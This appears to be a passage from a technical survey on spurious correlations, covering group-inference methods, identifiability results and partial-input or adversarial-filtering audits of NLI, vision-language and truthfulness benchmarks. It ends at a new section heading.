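If the reference model learns the intended feature first, its errors identify the wrong examples. Creager and colleagues showed this with colored digits whose color matched the label in 85% of the training images on average. With 25% of the labels wrong, shape could predict the label only 75% of the time, so ERM learned color. EIIL then reached 68.4% accuracy on test images with the color correlation reversed, while ERM scored 13.8% and a perfect shape classifier would score 75%. With fewer than 10% of the labels wrong, shape predicted the label better than color did, so ERM learned shape and did well by itself, while EIIL failed. When the reference model was built to use only color, EIIL did well at every noise level.

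A milder version of this problem explains the weak correlation of 0.43 in the table's last row. The task is to tell digits below five from the rest, with 95% of the 8s removed from the training set. An ordinary network already scores 93.9% on its worst group, so it gets many of the 8s right early and the nodes no longer match the groups.

A reference model can also be too accurate. If it classifies every training example correctly, the error set is empty and JTT reduces to ERM. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the reference model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse with less or more training. On skin lesions and on the digits with few 8s, the best setting that *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* found for JTT was a single epoch. A developer therefore cannot reuse a good stopping point from one dataset on another.

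Wrong labels cause problems even when the reference model is well chosen. Nam and colleagues point out that networks fit random labels late in training, as they do examples that break an easy correlation, so a high loss cannot distinguish mislabeled examples from these exceptions. LaBonte and colleagues similarly note that selecting errors tends to pick the hardest or noisiest examples. On MultiNLI, the network's accuracy on such examples was as low as 0% even after its last layer was adjusted on them.

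A single division into majority and minority also fails when there are two spurious attributes. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove this in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* for attributes that are independent of each other given the label. Suppose that the background matches the bird in 90% of 1,000 photographs and a photographer's signature matches it in 80%. The reference model relies on the background, so EIIL separates the 900 photographs where the background matches from the 100 where it does not. The signature matches in 80% of both groups (720 of 900 and 80 of 100), so it looks stable, and a method that searches for stable features will keep it.

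Chen and colleagues also found that the two parts EIIL splits the data into can have very different proportions of labels. On MultiNLI, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one part and 0.17 in the other. Their own method uses the reference model's predictions to sort examples into groups within which those predictions no longer help predict the label, then balances the labels in each group. The method still relies on the reference model having captured all the spurious features, and their proof assumes that it has.

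## Why inputs and labels alone do not identify the spurious feature

Methods that guess the groups from a reference model work only if that model relied on the spurious features. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that any method that receives only inputs and labels needs an assumption of this kind. Two different processes can produce exactly the same data, and a feature that is spurious under one can be the right feature to use under the other.

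### Two processes behind one dataset

Their example has a yes-or-no label Y and two yes-or-no features. X₁ matches the label in 75% of the examples and X₂ in 85%. The data come from two equally large environments. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one year. Nobody has recorded which environment each example came from.

Under the first process, X₁ is the stable feature. The label copies X₁ with probability 0.75 in both environments, and X₂ then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other. Under the second process, X₂ is the stable feature. The label copies X₂ with probability 0.85 in both environments, and X₁ then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one and 0.7 in the other. The table gives the share of examples in which each feature matches the label.

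| | Both match | Only X₁ matches | Only X₂ matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First process, environment 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| First process, environment 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| **First process, pooled** | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Second process, environment 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| Second process, environment 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
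| **Second process, pooled** | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Each entry for a single environment is the product of two probabilities, one for each feature. In the first row, both features match in 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the examples, and only X₁ matches in 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Each pooled row is the average of the two rows above it. The pooled rows are identical and both labels are equally common, so the pooled data have the same distribution under both processes.

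An algorithm that receives only the pooled data will therefore behave the same way under both processes, however much data it receives. Suppose the unstable feature matches the label in only 10% of test examples. A classifier that follows X₁ is then right 75% of the time under the first process and 10% under the second, while one that follows X₂ is right 10% of the time under the first and 85% under the second.

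A group annotation specifies which feature to treat as spurious. If X₂ is the annotated attribute, the classifier that follows X₁ is 75% accurate in all four groups, while the one that follows X₂ has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. If X₁ is the annotated attribute, the classifier that follows X₁ has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, and the one that follows X₂ has 85%. The inputs and labels are the same in both cases, so the annotation has to identify the spurious feature.

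### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues define the stable features as the direct causes of the label. They assume that the label depends only on these causes and independent noise, that all the features are in principle recoverable from the input, and that the spurious features are statistically related to the label. They prove that any pooled distribution of this kind could also come from a different process in which at least one of the originally spurious features is stable.

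The proof uses the fact that we can factor a joint distribution in any order. With x_v for the stable feature and x_s for the spurious one,

$$P(x_v, x_s, y) = P(x_s)\, P(y \mid x_s)\, P(x_v \mid y, x_s)$$

Read from left to right, the factors describe how to generate the data with the roles of the features exchanged. We first draw the spurious feature, then a label that depends on it, then the feature that used to be stable. In the example, we draw X₂, then a label that matches it with probability 0.85. X₁ then matches the label with probability 0.6375/0.85 = 0.75, which gives the second process. If there are several stable features, the proof exchanges only one of them.

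The proof reproduces the pooled distribution but does not build separate environments in which the new spurious feature varies. These environments are easy to build because we can write any random step as the average of two different ones, just as 0.75 is the average of 0.8 and 0.7.

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that for every learning algorithm, there is a family of distributions where a single classifier is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm, trained on one member, cannot exceed 50% accuracy on some other member. The proof uses two families that share a member. Any classifier that is more than 50% accurate on every member of one family is less than 50% accurate on some member of the other, and training data from the shared member do not show which family the test distribution comes from.

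The two-feature example works the same way if the unstable feature can match the label at any rate in the test data. To beat 50% on every test set of the first process, a classifier must usually output the value of X₁, whether or not X₂ agrees. That classifier falls below 50% on a test set of the second process where X₁ never matches the label.

### Colored digits with the roles exchanged

Lin and colleagues tested this with colored handwritten digits. The usual version follows the first process, with shape as X₁ and color as X₂. They also built a version that follows the second process, with color as the stable feature and shape as the unstable one. In both versions, the unstable feature matches the label in 10% of the test images.

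The table includes invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method by Arjovsky and colleagues designed to find features whose best classifier is the same in every environment. IRM was the only method in the table that received the environment labels.

| Method | Shape stable, training | Shape stable, test | Color stable, training | Color stable, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
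| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM, with environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the stable feature only | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The three methods without environments have almost the same training accuracy on both versions, as we would expect if the training data are indistinguishable. Each fails on one version. ERM relies on color, and EIIL relies on shape.

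Learning from Failure's low score on the first version is more surprising, since Nam and colleagues designed the method to resist easy cues such as color. A possible reason is that the label disagrees with the shape in a quarter of the images, and the method may also give some of these images high weights.

### Success where the assumption holds

Without an annotation, a method needs another basis for choosing shape over color. Most methods that infer groups assume that networks learn the spurious feature first. Puli and colleagues list a version of this assumption for JTT, and Creager (2023) states one for EIIL in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*.

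The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a method can still succeed on data that satisfies its assumption. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both points. The method, XRM, trains two networks on separate halves of the training data. When one network makes a confident mistake on an example it was not trained on, XRM often replaces the example's label with the network's wrong prediction, which makes both networks rely increasingly on the easy cue. After training, XRM infers that the examples either network gets wrong are the minority. XRM chooses its settings by the number of replaced labels, so it needs no group labels for tuning.

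Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups and 80.5% with human annotations. This is strong evidence that networks learn the annotated attribute early in these benchmarks. Pezeshki and colleagues then tested XRM on four versions of the colored digits.

| Stable feature | Shape matches label | Color matches label | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Stable feature alone |
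|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Color | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Color | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have the same pooled training data, and so do the last two. XRM did well when shape was the stable feature, and ERM did well when color was. This was true whichever feature correlated more strongly with the label, so ease of learning mattered more than correlation strength. A developer with only the pooled data would not know whether to use XRM or ERM.

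Environment labels are not always useful for group DRO. On colored digits, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 10.1% with the original environments and 69.7% with XRM's groups. Color matches the label 80% of the time in one original training environment and 90% in the other, so a classifier that follows color does well in both. IRM can use this difference, but group DRO minimizes only the worst environment's loss.

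### Time or place as a substitute

Lin and colleagues show that information weaker than environment labels can be enough to identify the spurious feature. Their method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place at which each example was recorded. It learns a function ρ that sorts the examples into environments by Z alone, so that the classifier's features look as unstable as possible across them, and it trains the classifier to use features that remain stable under such sortings.

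Z has to meet two conditions. For the stable features X_v and every sorting ρ,

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

and for each spurious feature X_s there must be some sorting ρ and some constant C > 0 with

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \geq C$$

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. The first condition means that Z adds no information about the label once we know the stable features. The second means that Z can separate examples where a spurious feature is more reliable from examples where it is less reliable.

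Suppose the two environments in the example are two years, and Z is the year. Under the first process, X₁ is 75% reliable in both years, so the year adds no information about the label once X₁ is known. Given X₂, the year lowers the uncertainty about the label from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. Under the second process, the year lowers the uncertainty given X₁ from 0.811 to 0.802 bits and leaves the uncertainty given X₂ unchanged. Data that include the year therefore distinguish the two processes, although the differences are small and take a reasonable number of examples to detect.

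Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the stable features under these two conditions, if the classifier is flexible enough, every feature adds some information of its own, and combining a spurious feature with others does not hide its instability. Under similar assumptions, both conditions are also necessary. ZIN discards a stable feature if the first fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and, with some changes, linear mixtures of features, but not neural networks in general.

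The first condition excludes any Z that directly causes the label or results from it. It also excludes sortings that can depend freely on the inputs and labels, as EIIL's can. In the example, EIIL could split the data by whether X₂ matches the label, which exposes X₂ as unstable, or by whether X₁ does, which exposes X₁ as unstable. Which split EIIL chooses depends only on the reference model.

Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize types of land cover in satellite data from outside Africa and tested them in Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% for ERM, 64.8% for EIIL, 62.5% for ZIN with climate variables and 66.1% for ZIN with latitude and longitude. They attribute the difference between the two versions of ZIN to the first condition, since climate helps predict the land cover itself.

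They also trained models to recognize smiling in CelebA, where gender was the spurious attribute. ERM had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one of CelebA's other annotations as Z, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was "High Cheekbones", which is a doubtful choice because smiling raises the cheeks.

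We cannot fully check the first condition from the data, because it refers to the stable features, which we are trying to find. Choosing Z therefore takes some knowledge of how the data arose. But it is often easier to judge that the date of a photograph has no direct effect on its label than to list every cue a network might misuse.

### Conditions on the inferred groups

Chen and colleagues state two conditions that inferred groups must meet. The first, falsity exposure, requires that if a function of the spurious features predicts the label, its relation to the label differs between at least two groups. The two groups in which the photographer's signature matched the bird 80% of the time violate this condition.

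The second condition, label balance, requires the labels to have the same proportions in every group. Suppose that a stable feature implies odds of 3 to 1 for one label over another when the two are equally common. In EIIL's two parts of MultiNLI, where the label ratios were 2.87 and 0.17, the same feature would imply odds of 8.6 to 1 and 0.5 to 1 by Bayes' theorem. A method that selects features by the stability of their relation to the label would then wrongly reject it.

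Chen and colleagues tested the conditions on digits with two spurious cues, color and a patch, where a classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy. With settings tuned on data from the test distribution, EIIL with IRM reached 63.6% and their own method 67.5%. Their method reached 70.2% when they gave it a reference model that used exactly the spurious cues, and 59.4% when they then unbalanced the labels. Because the method depends on a suitable reference model, these conditions don't remove the need for outside knowledge.

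Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, try to replace outside knowledge with a condition on the strength of the correlations. They study classifiers for graphs, such as molecules, and assume that the stable and spurious parts of a graph are never equally informative about the label. This assumption does not seem to resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although Chen, Bian and colleagues say it does. In the counterexample, X₂ is the stronger feature in both environments under both processes, so both processes meet the condition and still produce the same pooled data. To identify the spurious feature, we would also need to know whether the stronger feature is the stable one.

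Their experiments do not test this case, because no two of their four artificial datasets have the same match rates with the stable and spurious parts swapped. The match rates of the stable and spurious parts were 80% and 60%, 80% and 70%, 80% and 90%, and 70% and 90%. Their method did well on these datasets, whether the stable or the spurious part was stronger.

### Later results with known environments

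More recent results identify the stable features from data with known environments, so they are consistent with the theorem. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the causal graph of any acyclic model whose observed variables determine its hidden sources. The proof assumes that the causal mechanisms stay the same across environments while the distribution of the sources changes.

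*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions for identifying the stable predictors in a regression. The relation between the predictors and the outcome must vary between environments if a stable predictor is left out or a spurious one is added. Spurious predictors must also be unable to compensate exactly for a missing stable one. If the environments are all alike, the stable predictors can be impossible to identify.

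Environment labels are therefore useful only if the environments differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves this for a linear model in which the spurious features depend on the label. If that dependence is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the stable features. One sufficient condition for identifying them requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, but fewer can be enough if the spurious features have more structure. Halving the difference between environments quadruples the necessary sample size.

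Even identifiable features may be hard to find. The same study constructs problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data, but that no fast algorithm can solve if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as assumed. In its simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. These are worst cases, and the study also lists conditions under which fast methods work, such as when the correlations of spurious features visibly change between environments while those of stable features do not.

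## Hard subsets defined by the failures of partial-input baselines

Lin and colleagues proved that a method needs information besides inputs and labels to identify a spurious feature. When an input has two parts, knowledge of the task can provide that information. In natural language inference, the answer depends on both sentences, so a classifier trained on hypotheses alone, called a partial-input baseline, can be right only through unwanted cues or luck. Researchers can score other models without naming an attribute by measuring their accuracy on the test examples that the baseline gets wrong.

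### The easy and hard parts of SNLI

Gururangan and colleagues (2018) split the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets using the fastText classifier they had trained on hypotheses alone. The pairs it labeled correctly formed the easy subset, and the rest formed the hard subset. They then trained three models on the original training sets, with premises included. The table gives the accuracy of DIIN, the strongest of the three.

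| Test set | Share of pairs in the hard part | DIIN, all pairs | DIIN, easy part | DIIN, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 33.0% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, same genres | 46.1% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 47.7% | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

The other two models had similar gaps, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that all three relied heavily on annotation artifacts. Models have improved a good deal since then. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports 92.6% accuracy for RoBERTa on all of SNLI.

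The hard part accounts for far more cues than the six MultiNLI groups, which depend on four negation words. It excludes every pair that the baseline got right, whether the cue was "nobody", "because", "outdoors" or something no researcher has listed. But its contents depend on the baseline. FastText leaves 33% of SNLI in the hard part, while a hypothesis-only RoBERTa, which is right on 72.0% of pairs, would leave 28%. A pair can therefore move from hard to easy when someone trains a better baseline, and scores from different splits are not comparable.

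The split also doesn't explain why any single example is in the hard part, beyond the fact that a classifier mislabeled it. A neutral pair with "never", by contrast, belongs to its MultiNLI group because of its label and the negation word. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) similarly notes that a baseline score above chance suggests that the data contain spurious correlations but doesn't reveal which ones.

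### How selection changes the subset

Removing the examples that a partial-input baseline classifies correctly can reverse a cue's correlation with the label. Suppose a baseline answers "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains one of the four listed negation words. The table shows this rule applied to the MultiNLI test set that Sagawa and colleagues built.

| Label | Test pairs with a listed word | Pairs left in the hard part |
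|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 6,655 | 0 |
| Entailment | 886 | 886 |
| Neutral | 1,148 | 1,148 |

In the hard part, a listed word now rules out contradiction, and a classifier that answered "neutral" to all these pairs would be right 56% of the time without reading a premise. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this effect when they considered removing easy examples from the training data. They also pointed out that easy examples are still valid. Workers often replaced "dog" with "animal" to write an entailed hypothesis, and a model trained without such pairs may fail to learn that a dog is an animal.

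Luck also affects the split. Suppose that half of 3,000 test pairs contain a cue that reveals the label, and the other half contain none. The baseline labels every pair in the first half correctly and guesses among three labels on the rest.

| | Easy part | Hard part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a cue | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Pairs without a cue | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

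The baseline's accuracy is 66.7%, almost the same as fastText's on SNLI, but only half of the pairs contain a cue. A quarter of the easy part consists of lucky guesses. In general, if the baseline's accuracy is A, the share of pairs with a cue is

$$s = \frac{3A - 1}{2}$$

For MultiNLI pairs from the same genres, A is 53.9%, so s is 31%, and 43% of the easy part would be lucky guesses.

DIIN's scores show that the hard part is harder than pairs that merely lack a cue. If the lucky guesses were no different from the pairs in the hard part, DIIN would be right on about 64.1% of them, and its accuracy on the easy part could be at most 84.6%, even with a perfect score on the pairs with a cue. Its actual accuracy there was 87.6%. The hard part probably includes pairs whose cue points to the wrong label, such as neutral pairs with "never", as well as mislabeled pairs. The error sets that methods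 such as Just Train Twice train on mix the same kinds of examples.

A score on the hard part doesn't show how many errors a model makes on the rest of the data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where another system went wrong, notes that a judge's accuracy minus a simple predictor's equals its gains minus its losses. On SNLI, DIIN gained 24.0 points by correctly labeling pairs that fastText got wrong (72.7% of 33.0%) and lost 4.4 points by mislabeling pairs that fastText got right (6.6% of 67.0%). The difference, 19.6 points, matches the gap between their overall accuracies. A model with the same score on the hard part and twice the losses would be worse, so researchers should report results on both parts.

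### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering replaces the partial-input baseline with classifiers that use the whole input. The best-known algorithm, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which used it to build a test of commonsense reasoning. An earlier method had to retrain a large model in every round. AFLite trains the large model once and then works with simple classifiers:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, and discard that part.
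2. Use the model to turn every remaining example into an embedding.
3. Split these examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on the embeddings in one part and use it to label the other part.
4. For each example, compute the share of these classifiers that labeled it correctly when it was not in their training data. This is its predictability score.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a threshold, and return to step 3. Stop when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a set minimum.

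Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI with embeddings from RoBERTa. This cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000.

| | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 random pairs, so the smaller training set does not explain the fall. Repeated filtering also matters, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% when Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable pairs in a single pass with a single model.

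Filtering the training data helped on some new test sets. One was HANS, whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words but do not follow from it. RoBERTa did better on HANS after training on a filtered set of 182,000 pairs than after training on all 550,000, and its accuracy on one of the three kinds of example rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. The two versions scored about the same on several other test sets.

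Human scores fell by 10 points, which is a reason for caution, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may remove examples that are genuinely easy. A linear classifier on RoBERTa's embeddings can succeed through an artifact or because RoBERTa has learned the task, and AFLite removes examples in either case. Filtering also left some artifacts, since the hypothesis-only model still scored well above a third.

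### Ranking models by one model's failures

Filtering examples with a model also biases comparisons against that model. Suppose models A and B are each right on 900 of 1,000 examples, and their errors are independent. If we keep only A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B about 90%, though they are equally accurate on the full set.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for this effect with AFLite. They filtered the validation sets of four language tasks, including SNLI and MultiNLI, with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on every filtered set. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. The weakest models could not fall because they were already at the bottom. The bias is smaller than in the invented example because AFLite's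 simple classifiers do not copy the evaluated model exactly.

The rankings also changed with the choice of filter when the evaluated model played no part in the filtering. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were then so close that a few answers could reorder the models. Phang and colleagues accept that some of this instability is expected when most of the remaining examples are hard for all the models.

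They also found a problem with the labels. Five crowd workers had labeled each validation pair, and a pair needed at least three matching votes to enter the dataset. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less the workers had agreed on the remaining pairs, so a comparison on a filtered set depends heavily on the most disputed labels. Phang and colleagues suggest asking models to predict the distribution of people's answers instead of a single label, and they advise against judging a filtered dataset's difficulty by the model that filtered it.

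Dataset builders still select examples that models get wrong. For *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write inference examples about Southeast Asian cultures. They kept an example only if both a bag-of-words classifier and DeBERTa-v3, a strong inference model, got it wrong. Only 2.07% passed at the first attempt, and they had the rest rewritten and filtered again, up to four rounds in all. The benchmark's normal set has 1,443 examples from the first round, and its hard set has 717 rewritten ones. Because wrong labels tend to survive this kind of filter, native speakers then checked every example, and they changed 8.89% of the labels. One of the evaluated models, mDeBERTa, is a multilingual relative of DeBERTa-v3, so its score may be too low, given Phang and colleagues' results.

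Researchers can also build hard examples without using any model's errors. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, study fact-checking systems, which should answer "not enough information" when the evidence doesn't settle a claim. They record how each such example was made, for instance by pairing the claim with a blank placeholder or with a related passage that leaves the question open. They count the second kind as hard, and two people who checked 250 candidates found 10.8% invalid. A model trained only with placeholders had a perfect score on new placeholder examples but recognized none of 54 checked hard ones. This method documents why each example is hard, but it covers only the kinds of difficulty its designers thought of.

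### Does a full-input model use the cues?

A strong partial-input baseline shows that half of the input is enough to predict many of the labels, but it does not show whether a model trained on whole inputs relies on that half.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that a partial-input RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the rest of the input by hand so that the correct label changed. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis describes her riding it in a desert, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, she rides the ox through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows, but any cue in the hypothesis still points to the old label.

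They edited 300 SNLI premises this way. They also edited the hypotheses in 300 examples from δ-SNLI, where a model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and left the extra sentences unchanged. A RoBERTa model trained on whole inputs gave the new correct label in about 75% of the δ-SNLI examples. On SNLI, the result depended on the direction of the change.

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
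|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | |

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong baseline shows only that models might be ignoring the premise. The evidence supports this, since a model that used only the hypothesis would have failed on nearly every edited pair. But accuracy averaged 73% over the six cells, compared with 91% on SNLI's ordinary test set, so the cues may still have had some influence. Each cell has 50 examples, so the standard error of the 42% result is seven points.

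Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took examples that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random. The correct answer is then almost always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. They call the share of changed answers attentiveness, and they measured it on ten datasets for inference, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images.

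Attentiveness depended mainly on the dataset. On RTE, a small inference dataset with a weak partial-input baseline, it was between 97% and 100% for every model trained. On MultiNLI, it ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%, so every model kept at least 18% of its answers when the premise was replaced with an unrelated one. Attentiveness could also be high where the baseline was strong. It was above 95% on three reading-comprehension datasets where partial-input models beat the most common answer by 32 to 71 points.

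GPT-3's attentiveness on MultiNLI also depended on the prompt. It was 92.9% with no worked examples and 62.0% with three sets of them, although the examples improved its accuracy. Adding pairs with random premises, labeled neutral, to T5-large's training data raised its attentiveness on MultiNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% without changing its accuracy of 89.3%.

High attentiveness does not prove that a model reasons correctly. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that only measured word overlap would also change its answer. These results also leave the question open for SNLI, the dataset Srikanth and Rudinger used. Elazar and colleagues excluded it because many of its captions describe a man, a woman or a child, so a random caption can easily contradict a hypothesis about "a man". The neutral label was right in only 70% of the 50 pairs they checked.

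### What a weak baseline leaves undetected

A dataset may contain artifacts even if a partial-input baseline fails on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code letter to each premise and each hypothesis in SNLI, so that the two letters together determine the label.

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
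|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither letter alone carries any information about the label. A model that receives both sentences can determine the label from the two letters together and ignore everything else.

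Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the original SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT model was right on 70.1% of the test pairs. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly predicted "contradiction", apparently because captions with cameras tend to show people smiling. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only model got wrong, so a model can solve part of the hard subset with almost no information from the premise.

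### Text-only audits of visual benchmarks

Researchers now apply the same idea to benchmarks for large models. For questions about images, the partial-input baseline is a "blind" model that sees only the text. MMMU-Pro, for instance, first removes the questions in an older benchmark, MMMU, that text-only models could answer. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a blind test is not enough, because it measures what a model already knows and misses patterns that the model could learn from the benchmark's own questions.

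Their method divides the test questions into five parts, fine-tunes a text-only language model (Qwen2-7B) on the questions and answers in four of them, and scores it on the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score from a model that was not trained on it. The table compares these scores with those of the same model before fine-tuning. Gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

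| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and size in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (depth, counting and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains use question templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", and in CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases. MMMU has few such patterns, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. A blind test and a trained baseline therefore detect different problems, so removing the questions each one answers correctly would produce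 different hard subsets.

The patterns affect models that never train on the test set. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding didn't require the video.

They then used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the VSI-Bench questions. The fine-tuned model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7, whereas removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4. An automatic filter similar to AFLite widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7.

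Like a hard subset of MultiNLI, the filtered version may contain new patterns in the answers that pruning created, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat the audit on the remaining questions. Pruning also changed what the benchmark measures, since the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

### Answer-only audits of truthfulness benchmarks

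TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to pick out the true answers without seeing the questions. It used only six features of an answer's wording: the number of negations, whether it opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and how varied they are. It reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. Leaving out the number of negations lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while leaving out any other feature lowered it by less than a percentage point. The paper also cites a study in which a fine-tuned language model, shown only the answer choices, reached 83%.

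The same six features gave an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a test for invented answers, where the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The AUC was 0.821 on MedHallu, its medical counterpart, and only 0.641 on MultiNLI. Some benchmarks for large models are therefore easier to predict from crude cues than MultiNLI, a dataset well known for its annotation artifacts.

To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the six cues, then restored any pair that did no harm. The AUC on the 476 remaining pairs is 0.528, close to chance. AFLite, set to keep the same number of pairs, left an AUC of 0.603. AFLite removes pairs that are predictable from its embeddings, while the six-feature method targets known cues, so each removal can be explained.

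Namjoo and colleagues also wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answers had wording typical of true answers. They trained simple classifiers on embeddings from nine language models, once with all of TruthfulQA and once with the cleaned set. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the new pairs was 26.7% after training on the full set and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. Eight of the nine classifiers improved, though three of the gains could be due to chance. On 131 naturally worded pairs, none of the nine classifiers differed significantly between the two training sets.

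Cleaning may also remove legitimate evidence. TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial, and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation can be appropriate in those answers. They also cite Feng and colleagues' warning, because the six features come from the answers alone and cannot reveal a cue that depends on the question.

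## Attributes that nobody annotated

Worst-group accuracy reflects only the attributes that define its groups. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing these shortcuts can lead the model to rely on unknown ones.

### Two cues in one picture

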